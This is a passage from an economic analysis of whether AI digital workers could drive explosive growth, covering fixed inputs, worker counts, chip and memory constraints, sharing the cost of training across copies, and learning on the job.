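Output can't buy more land or minerals, so if these have a combined exponent of 5%, d can be at most 0.95. Because returns to research are 0.32, growth still accelerates as long as d is above 0.68, which means the combined exponent of all fixed inputs must be below 32%.

| What output can buy | d | λ/β + d | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines only | 0.30 | 0.62 | Depends on population growth |
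| Machines and digital workers; fixed inputs 40% | 0.60 | 0.92 | Fades unless population grows |
| Machines and digital workers; fixed inputs 32% | 0.68 | 1.00 | Exponential |
| Machines and digital workers; fixed inputs 5% | 0.95 | 1.27 | Hyperbolic |
| Machines and digital workers; no fixed inputs | 1.00 | 1.32 | Hyperbolic |

Trammell and Korinek put the current share of natural resources in output below 5% and see no clear upward trend. In a case they consider where technology improves at a fixed rate regardless of research spending, long-run growth is the growth rate of technology divided by the exponent on inputs that output can't buy. If technology improves by 1% a year and land's exponent is 5%, automating all labour raises growth from 1.5% to 20%. Hanson's assumption of diminishing returns has the same effect as a fixed input with an exponent of 23%, which is why his model gave growth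 of only 4.3% with constant computer prices.

In *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), the policy group Foundation for American Innovation objects that these results fail if returns to accumulable inputs are even slightly below constant, because growth then eventually slows. The group also doubts that returns to research will stay at 0.32 and expects them to fall towards zero without a major breakthrough. If they reached zero, any fixed input would prevent lasting acceleration.

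The objection is correct about the long run but matters less over a few decades. In the worst case, with no returns to research and a land exponent of 5%, an economy that started out growing by 30% a year would still be growing by about 24% a year after its machines and digital workers had multiplied a hundredfold. The explosive phase would end, but the world would have changed enormously by then.

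A more serious problem is that the exponent on land may not stay at 5%. The production function used here assumes that firms can replace scarce land with more machines and workers at a steady rate. If they can't, land limits output, and Trammell and Korinek show that its share of output then rises towards 100%. Once that share passed 32%, growth would stop accelerating, even with returns to research at 0.32.

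How soon that would happen depends on how much of the fixed inputs is still unused. By Trammell and Korinek's figures, people use less than one five-thousandth of the energy that reaches the Earth as sunlight. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. They conclude that output could grow roughly a hundredfold before either energy or land became a hard limit, even if neither were used more efficiently. At 30% growth a year, that would take less than 18 years. Fixed inputs are therefore more likely to cut explosive growth short than to prevent it from starting, though some, such as land in city centres, are already scarce.

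### More goods or richer people

Digital workers add output but no consumers, so each existing person would have to consume far more to absorb it. Erdil and Besiroglu raise this as an important criticism of their first model, in which technology does not change. A family that already has a car and a refrigerator may gain little from ten more of each.

They reply that rich people already consume far more than others with the same technology. In most countries, raising everyone to the living standard of the wealthiest residents would multiply output by orders of magnitude without requiring any inventions. They add that resource limits are no more restrictive when each person consumes more than when there are more people. Digital workers could also change occupation, so extra labour could provide private tutors, full-time nurses and custom-built houses rather than more refrigerators.

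This reply works well for the first tenfold increase and less well for later ones. The Foundation for American Innovation observes that even Jay Leno, the television host known for his car collection, has only 24 hours in a day and can't drive all his cars at once. It argues that if owners kept reinvesting their income without consuming more, the economy would end up with useless investment, like China's empty cities. Some of what the rich buy is also scarce by nature, such as a house on a particular beach, and even the richest person in 1900 couldn't buy an antibiotic.

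Whether people would lose interest in further growth depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls. Trammell and Korinek find that, under standard assumptions about preferences, people keep saving enough for growth to continue accelerating when machine technology improves, unless their willingness to postpone consumption falls fast enough as they get richer. There is little evidence on this point because nobody has observed consumers with a hundred times today's average income.

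Erdil and Besiroglu see "some kernel of truth" in the criticism and expect explosive growth to be significantly harder if AI can't speed up research. But even in their second model, growth relies heavily on quantity. On the model's long-run path, with λ = 1, technology improves only threefold while output rises a hundredfold. In an economy with human workers, technology would have to improve 25-fold for output per person to rise a hundredfold, because investment alone can't raise it that much. After a hundredfold rise in output, people in the digital-worker economy would therefore have far fewer new inventions to spend it on than past growth of that size would have brought.

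## How many digital workers there could be and how fast their number grows

Growth in a digital-worker economy depends heavily on how many digital workers the world's computers could run. Digital workers are harder to count than people because the same chips can run one large model or many small ones, and a single model can answer thousands of users at once. Researchers therefore estimate how much work the computers do in a day and divide it by how much one person does in a day.

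### Counting OpenAI's digital workers

Epoch AI did this in 2025 for OpenAI, whose main model at the time was GPT-5. Language models read and write in tokens, each a short word or part of a longer one, so the calculation starts with the number of tokens OpenAI's computers produced in a day.

OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.1 million H100 chips and used 44% of it, or 480,000 chips, to run finished models. Even running well below their top speed, as chips usually do in this work, these could perform about 10^25 arithmetic operations a day. GPT-5 probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token, which gives 17 to 100 trillion tokens a day. Usage figures suggest a total near the lower end of that range. ChatGPT sent about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter more for other companies' software that runs on the model, that is 20 trillion tokens a day.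 Epoch AI's median estimate is 19 trillion.

Epoch AI estimated the tokens in a person's working day from a thinking speed of 380 words a minute, because counting only spoken or written words would leave out most thinking. This gives about 240,000 tokens in eight hours, and by that measure OpenAI would have had 80 million digital workers. The estimate treats a GPT-5 token as worth the same as a token of human thought, which is wrong for many tasks. GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a human translator would use, but it needs many more than a human would for programming.

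Another method measures how many tokens an AI uses to do a task that takes a person a known amount of time. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, has timed people on a set of programming tasks. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, or 800,000 to 8 million for an eight-hour day. On this basis, OpenAI had between 2.4 million and 24 million digital workers. This method is probably better because it compares AI and people on the same work, but it covers only software.

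Epoch AI combined the two methods into a median of 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

Earlier estimates divided computing power by an estimate for the human brain, as Erdil and Besiroglu did to find the price of a digital worker. At 10^15 operations a second, a brain performs 8.6 × 10^19 a day, so OpenAI's 10^25 would be enough for only about 116,000 brains, which Epoch AI rounds to 100,000. (Epoch AI calls this 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but 7 million is about 60 times 116,000.)

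The gap arises because GPT-5 did a day's worth of programming with far less computing than the brain is estimated to use. The estimate for the brain may be too high, or the comparison may unfairly favor GPT-5, which did not have to see, move or keep learning as a person does. An estimate based on the brain would also stay the same however much AI software improved.

If 480,000 chips run 7 million digital workers, each worker needs about 7% of a chip. At $30,000 a chip, that is about $2,000 of hardware, far less than the $15,000 in the previous section. But the growth formula in that section applies only to digital workers who can do every task, and GPT-5 couldn't.

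### What the counts mean

Epoch AI's figure of 7 million digital workers applies only to tasks that the AI systems of 2025 could already do. The systems were cheaper than people on those tasks. For example, an hour of debugging by a software engineer costs $50 to $100, while GPT-5 could do the same job for $1 to $10. But OpenAI could not have replaced 7 million employees, because most jobs also include tasks that GPT-5 would have failed no matter how many tokens it used.

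This is still true of newer models. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 it tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees. Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use* summarises a similar test from October, which found that models handle well-defined tasks reliably but fail at the more open-ended parts. If a digital worker must be able to do everything a person can, there are currently none.

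Token counts can also mislead because models read much more than they write. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) cites an estimate that all AI providers together process about 5 billion tokens a second. Dividing by 240,000 tokens a day would give 1.8 billion digital workers. If models write only one of every nine tokens, the ratio Epoch AI assumes for ordinary requests, the number falls to 200 million. Using METR's tasks instead of thinking speed lowers it to between 6 and 60 million. The problem is worse for agents, AI systems that work through a task in many steps, because most of the tokens they use are text they have already seen (Downing, *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, 2026).

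### Counts for 2026 and 2027

The most detailed recent count, *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026), starts from the high-bandwidth memory that manufacturers are expected to ship from 2025 through 2027. It calculates how many of Nvidia's GB300 chips this memory could supply, then multiplies by the number of agents each chip can run at once. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives the result as 30 to 170 million agents running today's best models. An agent can run for 168 hours a week and an employee works about 40, so these agents would work as many hours as 140 to 720 million full-time workers. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents, which would work as many hours as 8 billion workers. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

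Comparing the estimate of 7 million with the newer estimates of hundreds of millions does not give a growth rate, because the newer ones cover the whole world instead of one company, assume every chip runs agents, and count an hour of running time as an hour of work.

Different assumptions can give a much lower number. The personal blog post *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (01.me, 2026) puts the worldwide total of digital employees in early 2026 at 6.8 million. One reason is that it assumes each digital employee uses about 2.9 million tokens per working day, twelve times the human thinking rate that Epoch AI used.

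### Chips, spending and software

The number of digital workers can grow because companies spend more on chips, because each dollar buys more computing, or because software gets more work out of the same computing.

Emberson found in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total stock of AI computing had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The stock had passed the equivalent of 15 million H100s by January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that growth in the new computing power sold each quarter has slowed from about sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

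The 49% annual rise in performance per dollar accounts for less than half of that 2.5-fold growth. Performance per dollar has risen at a similar rate over a longer period. Epoch AI found that Nvidia's GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 from 2016. The rest of the 2.5-fold growth comes from spending on new chips, which rose about 70% a year (2.5 divided by 1.49). Spending on computing has grown much faster at some individual companies. Anthropic spent $433 million on it in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

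Software progress is harder to measure. Roodman and Emberson, whose work Stewart summarises, found that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or roughly 13-fold a year. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) had earlier estimated a five- to tenfold annual decline. These declines partly reflect cheaper hardware. Removing that effect from the 13-fold figure leaves a decline of about 8.5-fold a year from software and anything else that lowers prices, such as thinner profit margins.

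| | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Spending on new AI chips | 1.7-fold |
| Computing power per dollar | 1.5-fold |
| Software efficiency and other price cuts | 8.5-fold |
| All three together: digital workers of a fixed ability | about 22-fold |
| Human labour force | 1.01-fold |

The 22-fold figure applies only to digital workers of a fixed ability, and companies usually want better ones. If they kept switching to the newest model, and each model needed as much computing as the last, their digital workforce would grow only as fast as the hardware. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that raw computing power grew 2.6-fold over the past year, while the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold. Capacity for agents grew faster because newer chips also have better memory and faster connections to each other. The AI Corner, a newsletter, reports an estimate between 4.6-fold and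 22-fold: the AI workforce at OpenAI and Anthropic grows about tenfold a year, through four- to fivefold growth in computing and a threefold gain in efficiency.

Fixed ability is the right measure for the growth models because they define a digital worker as the equal of one person. It is less clear that the cost of such a worker would keep falling 13-fold a year, because Roodman and Emberson's benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games of skill, where it is easy to tell whether the cheaper model did as well.

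Even the slowest of these rates, 2.6-fold a year, is much faster than human labour forces grow. At that rate, a labour force doubles in less than nine months, compared with 70 years at 1% a year. Starting from 7 million, the number of digital workers would rise by 11 million in the first year, 29 million in the second and 76 million in the third. Growth of 1% adds about 35 million people a year to the world's roughly 3.5 billion human workers.

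But much of the recent growth in chips comes from enthusiastic investors devoting a rising share of spending to them, and that share has a limit. Investment in AI data centres and their equipment reached 1.4% of US output in early 2026, twice its share before the boom, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. If it kept rising by 70% a year in an economy growing by 3%, it would reach 20% of output, the saving rate used in the previous section, in a little over five years. After that, spending on chips could keep growing this fast only if AI made the whole economy grow much faster, through the feedback loop in the growth models.

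Individual AI companies face a similar limit sooner. Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that about a third of the computing power coming online in 2026 is for OpenAI and Anthropic. Their combined share can at most triple, and after that their computing power can grow only as fast as world production.

### Memory, machines and electricity

An advanced AI chip needs a processor, stacks of high-bandwidth memory and special packaging to join them. Epoch AI found that the four largest designers of AI chips used more than 90% of the world's supply of this memory and packaging in 2025. They can't get much more by outbidding other buyers, so suppliers have to build new plants to increase supply.

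Memory is especially important for agents. To write one token, a chip has to read the model and a stored record of the text so far from memory, and for a long task that record is large. Epoch AI calculated how fast Nvidia's newest chips, as of late 2025, could run Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Together, the chips could write 20 billion tokens a second with requests of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million, one-fortieth as many, with requests of 128,000 tokens, which are common in long programming sessions.

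A new memory plant costs $15–20 billion and usually takes several years to start production, according to CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem*. TechSpot's *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand* reports that analysts expect supply to meet only about 60% of demand for high-bandwidth memory at the end of 2027. The market research firm TrendForce forecasts that revenue from DRAM, the main type of computer memory, will quadruple in 2026. Factories can't expand nearly that fast, so most of the increase must come from higher prices.

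Chip production depends in turn on the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. It produces about 70 a year and may reach 100 by 2030, according to *Deep Dive on the 3 Big Bottlenecks to Scaling AI Compute* (2026), notes on an interview with Dylan Patel. He estimates that a gigawatt of AI chips requires 3.5 machines. One year's machines could therefore add 20 gigawatts to annual chip production if they made only AI chips. That is large compared with the existing stock, so memory will probably be the tighter limit for the next few years.

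The 15 million H100 equivalents of early 2026 needed over 10 gigawatts of electricity, about twice as much as New York City, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). At Epoch AI's 2025 ratio of chips to digital workers, that is about 46 watts per worker. A billion workers would therefore need about 46 gigawatts, enough for 46 data centres about the size of today's largest. Each data centre would need a grid connection or its own power plant. Patel considers electricity a solvable problem because many kinds of generator are available. But bigger projects take longer to build, and Epoch AI expects these delays to slow the growth of AI companies' computing stock.

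### When a chip can earn a wage

With supply this slow to respond, a better AI system could make chips more expensive. In *Import AI 467*, Clark quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who argues that an H100 able to do a human software engineer's job should rent for over $250,000 a year. That is 15 times the rental price he cites and about ten times October's $2.74 an hour. An employer who offered much less than an engineer's salary for the chip would be outbid by a competitor.

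The growth formula in the previous section assumes a constant cost per digital worker. Suppose spending on digital workers doubles in a year but manufacturers can make only 20% more of them. Each one would then cost 67% more. If the cost started at $15,000, it would rise to $25,000, and with a saving rate of 20% the formula would give growth of 21% a year instead of 30%. The price could go much higher because, on the same US figures, a digital worker who can do every task is a good investment at any price up to about $900,000.

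However, much of a high chip price would be profit rather than production cost. Chipmakers and chip owners could invest that profit in new factories, and the cost per digital worker should then fall back towards the cost of production.

Rents might also end up well below $250,000. A reader of Patel's post on the Dwarkesh Podcast site objected that the first AI engineers might earn a human salary, but the rent could fall to $50,000 once AI did most of the coding. This is plausible, because millions of extra engineers would push down engineering pay. The same reader pointed out, though, that chips would still be scarce.

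Rents for H100s have risen, but the price American businesses pay per million tokens fell 41%, from a peak of $1.15 in March to 68 cents, according to figures that Fortune (2026) reported in September. If a chip costs 40% more to rent but produces twice as many tokens, each token still costs 30% less. Businesses were also moving to cheaper models, and the share of usage going to the most advanced ones fell from 53% to 45% between early August and September. Epoch AI had estimated in May that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and the capacity to produce them only 3.4-fold, so it expected the largest models to become more expensive and everyday users to switch to smaller ones.

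There could also be a glut of computing power. Li and Bye calculate that if only a fifth of the computing power they count brought in revenue at current prices, AI companies would take in $2.6–5.3 trillion a year. On the current trend, the leading developers' revenue would reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Unless demand grows faster than this trend, prices would have to fall or chips would sit idle.

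### Robots

Patel expects computing to become cheap again once robots can build the whole supply chain, from chip factories to power plants. Robots would also let digital workers do physical jobs, which more data centres alone would not allow.

Software for controlling robots is improving quickly. In a test by Anthropic that Clark describes, people working with its Claude model in August 2025 took 181 minutes to complete a set of tasks with a four-legged robot. By May 2026, a newer Claude model working alone finished all but one of the tasks in under ten minutes. But a robot can do only one physical job at a time, and each additional robot needs motors, batteries and metal. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a price of $100,000 per industrial robot. At that price, giving bodies to 35 million digital workers, about as many as the human labour force gains in a year, would cost $3.5 trillion.

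## No childhood or schooling: training one model and running many copies

Raising and schooling a new human worker takes around two decades, and the cost recurs with every child. A new digital worker can start as soon as there is a chip to run it on, and it begins with everything the model learned in training. The time and the cost affect growth differently.

### What a delay does to growth

The following toy model is this report's own illustration. Suppose that each year the existing workers can pay for new ones equal to 32% of their number, and that the new workers become productive τ years later. (The 32% is unrelated to the 0.32 for returns to research. It is close to the growth rate that Erdil and Besiroglu's formula gives for digital workers who cost $15,000.) If the workforce grows at a steady rate g, it was smaller by a factor of e^(gτ) when it paid for the people who start work today.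 The growth rate is therefore 0.32 divided by e^(gτ), or

g × e^(gτ) = 0.32

With no delay, the workforce grows by 32% a year. A delay of one year lowers this to about 25%, and a delay of twenty years to about 7%. The twenty-year delay would apply if the duplicating machine in Karnofsky's example produced newborn babies instead of adults. At that growth rate, the economy of twenty years ago was less than a quarter of today's size, so it could pay for less than a quarter as many newcomers.

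Making workers cheaper raises growth only a little when the delay is long. If each worker could pay for one new worker a year instead of about a third of one, growth would triple to 100% without a delay, but would rise only from 7% to 11% with a twenty-year delay. For growth to reach 30% with that delay, each worker would have to pay for 121 new ones every year. Childhood would therefore practically rule out explosive growth from a larger human workforce, even if people had as many children as the economy could afford.

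Erdil and Besiroglu test the effect of investment delays in an appendix. In their version, some investment produces results at once and some takes much longer. If τ is the average delay and growth without delay is again 32%, their equations simplify to g × (1 + gτ) = 0.32. Growth falls less than in the toy model because 1 + gτ is smaller than e^(gτ).

| Delay | Growth if every worker starts after exactly this delay | Growth if this is only the average delay |
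|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 32% |
| 1 year | 25% | 25% |
| 2 years | 21% | 22% |
| 5 years | 15% | 17% |
| 20 years | 7% | 10% |

Erdil and Besiroglu think delays of a few years are most likely. They calculate that such delays could cut growth to roughly 60% of the original prediction, and consider this small compared with the uncertainty about their other numbers. That is reasonable if the question is whether growth would be far above today's 3%. But a prediction of 30% would fall to about 19%, which is no longer explosive. They also write that delays matter little unless they are much longer than 18 months. This seems to understate the effect, since in their own model an average delay of 18 months reduces growth from 30% to 22%.

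For digital workers, the delay comes from the hardware. New memory plants take several years to start production, so an economy that had to build its chip factories first would be closer to the two- and five-year rows of the table than to the top rows.

### The burden of knowledge

Schools have to teach each person separately, and Benjamin Jones (2009) argues in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* that each generation of researchers has to master more existing knowledge before it can add to it. (He is not the Jones behind the semi-endogenous model.) Researchers can respond by studying for longer or by specialising more narrowly. Either way, each achieves less alone, and specialists have to work in teams.

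An earlier paper, Benjamin Jones's *Age and Great Invention* (2005), looks for this burden in the careers of Nobel Prize winners and inventors listed in almanacs of technology. Over the twentieth century, the average age at which they did their great work rose by about six years, or about eight after adjusting for field and country of birth. Only 7% did their great work by age 26, when Einstein and Dirac made their first major contributions.

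An ageing population could cause the same trend, because there are more 50-year-olds to make discoveries. To separate the two explanations, Jones modelled the chance that a discovery comes from a given age group as depending on the group's size, taken from population data, and on how productive its members are. Most of the remaining change came from innovators starting later. They began producing major ideas at about 23 at the beginning of the century and at about 31 at the end, and they didn't make up for the delay by becoming more productive after middle age. A rising age at completing a PhD accounts for part of the delay. Jones also looked at athletes, who don't have a growing body of knowledge to learn, and found no upward trend in the ages at which they set world records or won baseball's award for most valuable player.

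Starting at 31 instead of 23 removes about a fifth of the career of someone who works until 65. Nobel Prize winners are unusual, but there is similar evidence that expertise has narrowed in ordinary research. In a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, *AI in Research & Development* (2026), Jones described Hill and colleagues' study of papers and patents, which found that the further researchers moved from their previous work, the less impact their new work had. This penalty was larger in the 2010s than in the 1970s.

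AI might avoid much of this burden because a single model can train on nearly all available text. Jones mentioned GNoME as an example of what broad search can do. This specialised system from Google DeepMind suggested about ten times as many stable materials as people knew before. He cautioned that such suggestions are often only the beginning of a research project.

If AI researchers do escape the burden of knowledge, Bloom and colleagues' estimate of 0.32 for the returns to research may be too low for them. The estimate comes from human researchers, so it partly reflects how much longer people must study and how narrowly they must specialise. But AI researchers would still make the easy discoveries first, and nobody has measured how much each cause affects the estimate.

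*Artificial Intelligence and the Brain* (Mi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models growth when AI condenses existing knowledge and people combine the results into new ideas. This saves effort, but the AI may leave out information that would later have proved valuable. Faster AI progress can slow innovation when knowledge is neither very scarce nor very abundant. This risk applies less to an AI that does a researcher's whole job, because it could go back to the original sources.

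### Sharing the cost of training

A developer pays to train a model once, no matter how many copies it then runs. According to a projection that Epoch AI cites, OpenAI spent about $9 billion in 2025 on computing for research and development, which includes experiments as well as finished models. That is about $1,300 for each of the 7 million digital workers that Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI, far less than a year of school costs in a rich country. If OpenAI ran twice as many copies, the figure would fall to $650 each.

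This figure is very rough. Epoch AI's range for the number of digital workers was so wide that the cost per worker could be anywhere from $30 to $22,500, and those workers could do only some of the tasks that people do. The $9 billion is also a yearly expense, because OpenAI keeps developing new models, so it is closer to the cost of retraining an entire staff every year than to the cost of schooling them once.

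Developers can also choose which worker to copy. People differ in ability, so an economy that needs more workers has to employ average people as well as excellent ones. A developer can train ten versions of a model, test them, and run only the best. If the best does 30% more work than the average, every copy does 30% more. The developer gets this gain once per generation of models, and the copies share any weaknesses the tests missed.

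### Why doubling the computing power can quadruple output

Because all copies share the same training, each chip can become more productive as the stock of chips grows. Epoch AI's *Train Once, Deploy Many* (2025), by Erdil and Besiroglu, calculates the size of this effect. T stands for the computing power a developer uses to train a model, and I stands for the computing power used to run it (inference).

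The calculation assumes that, for a given model, doubling I doubles output, because twice as many copies can run. It also assumes that developers can exchange training for inference. If they divide training by x, they can keep output the same by multiplying inference by x^c, for instance by letting the model reason for longer. The exponent c describes the terms of this exchange. (It has nothing to do with the c that stood for the cost of a digital worker.)

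Now imagine reducing training from T to a single unit. That means dividing it by T, so inference has to rise from I to I × T^c to keep output the same. At one unit of training, output depends only on the amount of inference. It follows that

output ∝ I × T^c

The table starts with a model that uses one unit of computing for training and one for inference, where a unit could be 10^26 arithmetic operations.

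| Training | Inference | Output if c = 1 | Output if c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2.8 |

People don't get this advantage from schooling. Suppose a person's output also equals their schooling raised to the power c. If a country divides total schooling T equally among L people, each gets T/L, and the country's output is L × (T/L)^c. Doubling both the people and the schooling leaves T/L unchanged, so output only doubles. With AI, every copy benefits from all of T, because a trained model is non-rival, like the disk drive design in Romer's example, whereas each hour of teaching goes to particular pupils.

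Human economies have increasing returns from new ideas. AI economies would have those too, plus the returns from shared training. In the earlier growth model, growth accelerated when λ/β + d was greater than 1. If digital labour is proportional to I × T^c and has an exponent of 0.7 in the production function, d rises from 1 to 1 + 0.7c. With c = 1, d is 1.7, so growth would accelerate even if research had no returns.

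Erdil and Besiroglu illustrate this with an economy in which AI systems make computer chips, half the chips train models and the other half run them. All output is reinvested in chips, nothing wears out, and c is 1. If the stock of chips starts at 1, their equations give a stock of 1.9 after one unit of time, 6.3 after two and about 400 after three. The stock becomes infinite at 3.14. In the exact solution, each doubling of the number of chips eventually raises the growth rate by about 41%. Erdil and Besiroglu describe the growth rate as doubling, but the increase is smaller because the accumulated training lags behind the number of chips. It is still much larger than the 18% per doubling of output that research alone produced in the earlier model.

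### How far developers can trade training for inference

The value of c depends on the technique. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reproduces estimates that Villalobos and Atkinson made in 2023. The last column below shows the values of c that these estimates imply.

| Technique | Largest change in training | Largest change in inference | Implied c |
|---|---|---|---|
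| Training a smaller model on more data | 16-fold | 5-fold | 0.6 |
| Searching through possible moves in a game | 40-fold | 40-fold | 1 |
| Pruning, which removes parts of a model | 10-fold | 10-fold | 1 |
| Many attempts, with answers that are expensive to check | 10-fold | 28-fold | 1.5 |
| Many attempts, with answers that are cheap to check | 1,000-fold | 1,000,000-fold | 2 |

A c of 1 is therefore a rough middle value. Most of the techniques stop helping after a factor of 10 to 40, but developers can combine some of them to go further.

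If c is near 1, developers should use about as much computing for training as for inference. A developer that uses 1 unit for training and 100 for inference could instead use 10 for each and give users the same results with about a fifth of the computing. In general, training should get c/(1+c) of the total. OpenAI's 44% for running finished models fits this reasonably well, although the remaining 56% also covered experiments.

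*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) provides newer evidence that developers can reduce inference compute by training more. It looks for the combination of model size, training data and number of attempts at each problem that uses compute most efficiently. When a model will make many attempts, the best choice is a smaller model trained on much more data than usual. This remained true after further training on examples of good answers.

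The exchange may be less favourable for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord compared benchmark results for OpenAI's reasoning models. He found that matching the gain from 100 times more inference typically takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning, which implies a c of 0.5. He also expects most further gains from this approach to require longer reasoning. Each copy has to do its own reasoning, so developers can't share that computation among copies.

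In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI agrees that harder tasks often need longer reasoning, but doubts the 10,000-fold figure. The key chart has few data points and no numbers on its computing axis. In another study, a newer reinforcement learning method improved more than twice as fast with extra computing as a standard one. An improvement of that size would bring c back to about 1, though the study used far less computing than OpenAI's models did.

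The cost of achieving a given result also falls after a model's release. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27% of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed 5 million tokens to match that score. Each token was more expensive, but the total cost still fell to about a third in eight months. Part of this saving came from training smaller models to imitate larger ones, which shifts spending from inference to training. Epoch AI warns that such models can be brittle and may do better on benchmarks than in real work.

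Training can replace inference only up to a point, because producing a token takes at least one arithmetic operation and a model eventually stops getting better at a given task with more training. Erdil and Besiroglu accept this and expect increasing returns only for some number of doublings. But they point out that developers don't need to replace nearly all inference with training. If both grow together, small substitutions between them are enough for increasing returns, as long as these still work at the larger scale.

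Even a limited exchange of training for inference could have a large effect in an economy that can buy workers. Suppose extra training cuts the inference each digital worker needs by a factor of ten, then brings no further gains. If the cost per worker falls from $15,000 to $1,500, the earlier formula gives growth of 150% a year instead of 30% at the same saving rate, ignoring the cost of the extra training and any shortage of chips. Growth would remain at the higher rate but stop accelerating from this source.

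### Months of training for each generation

Models need time to train, though far less than people. Epoch AI finds that training runs for the largest language models have lengthened by about 40% a year since 2020. It estimates that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, because a developer could start later with better chips and software and get a better model for the same money. On the current trend, runs will reach this limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

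Longer training runs have provided about a third of the growth in training computing since 2018. Once runs stop getting longer, developers will need to add chips faster to keep training computing growing at the same rate. Competition may also shorten runs. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI used less computing to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 partly because a longer run would have delayed GPT-5's release.

The months spent training a model don't delay growth in the workforce as childhood does. A chip that leaves the factory during a training run can immediately run the previous model, so training delays improvements in AI workers but not increases in their number. In the toy model, τ is therefore still the time it takes to build hardware.

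A model's parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned, normally stay fixed after its release, so developers have to repeat at least some of the training with each generation. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* gives the example of a programming model from January that has no information about software libraries released in March. It can look them up, but this doesn't change its parameters.

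Another difficulty is getting training data. Some people argue that AI needs millions of examples of every job, which would take years or decades to collect. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that data shortages would slow rapid AI progress but not prevent it.

### Learning on the job

People keep learning after they leave school, and much of an employee's value comes from experience in a particular job. AI systems are still weak at this. Epoch AI's *Our latest benchmark suggests AI struggles to learn from experience* describes a test in which models repeatedly play the complex board game Earthborne Rangers. Epoch AI has so far seen little evidence that they learn from their mistakes.

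One game is a narrow test. *Continual Learning Bench*, from a 2026 machine learning conference, covers six fields, including software engineering and disease outbreak forecasting. Its tasks share a hidden structure, such as an opponent's strategy, which a system can discover only if it remembers earlier tasks. The benchmark can therefore distinguish learning from general ability.

Most current methods for helping a model learn after release leave its parameters unchanged and change what it reads. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* that the field largely treats such learning as a question of managing this material. For example, a model can write notes for its later self. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that better notes and longer working memory will make this approach quite useful over 2026 and 2027. The alternative is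 to update the parameters while the model works, but this usually makes it forget earlier knowledge.

People disagree about how soon that will change. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that recent research has brought learning by updating parameters closer than people commonly assume. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Epoch AI's game results don't show such a solution yet.

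Letting models keep learning after deployment would also create a safety problem. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that a developer can delete a harmful document from a model's reading material, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from its parameters. Companies may therefore prefer to keep models fixed for some jobs even when they no longer have to.

The economic gain could be very large, however. Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026) that AI companies are throwing away their most valuable data. When a person learns from a difficult case, colleagues benefit only if that person teaches them. If a developer could combine what a million copies learned, it could give all of it to every copy. Running the model would then also train it, so an increase in I in the formula above would raise T at no extra cost.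 The gains would probably diminish, since the millionth copy in the same occupation would mostly see cases that the others had already seen.

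## Thinking speed compared with the number of researchers

Copying adds researchers, but an AI researcher could also think faster than a person. Ten researchers at normal speed and one at ten times that speed wouldn't get equally far, even though both put in the same number of hours of thought and could be counted as R = 10 in the idea production function. Much of research has to happen in order, because the result of one experiment determines what the next one should be, so extra researchers can't start the next step until the current one is finished.

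### Ten times as fast or ten times as many

Imagine that everything in a laboratory speeds up tenfold, including the people, the computers, the experiments and the deliveries. The laboratory then does ten years' work in one year. Nobody has more colleagues to coordinate with than before, so progress is exactly ten times as fast. If the laboratory instead hires ten times as many people, the parallelization penalty λ applies. For N researchers who think at v times human speed,

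rate of progress ∝ v × N^λ

as long as everything they depend on speeds up too.

Duplicated work is one reason λ is below 1, and communication is another. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) extends Brooks's law, a rule from software engineering, to teams of people and AI systems. Under this rule, communication overhead grows with the square of the team's size. Ten people form 45 pairs who may need to talk, and a hundred people form 4,950.

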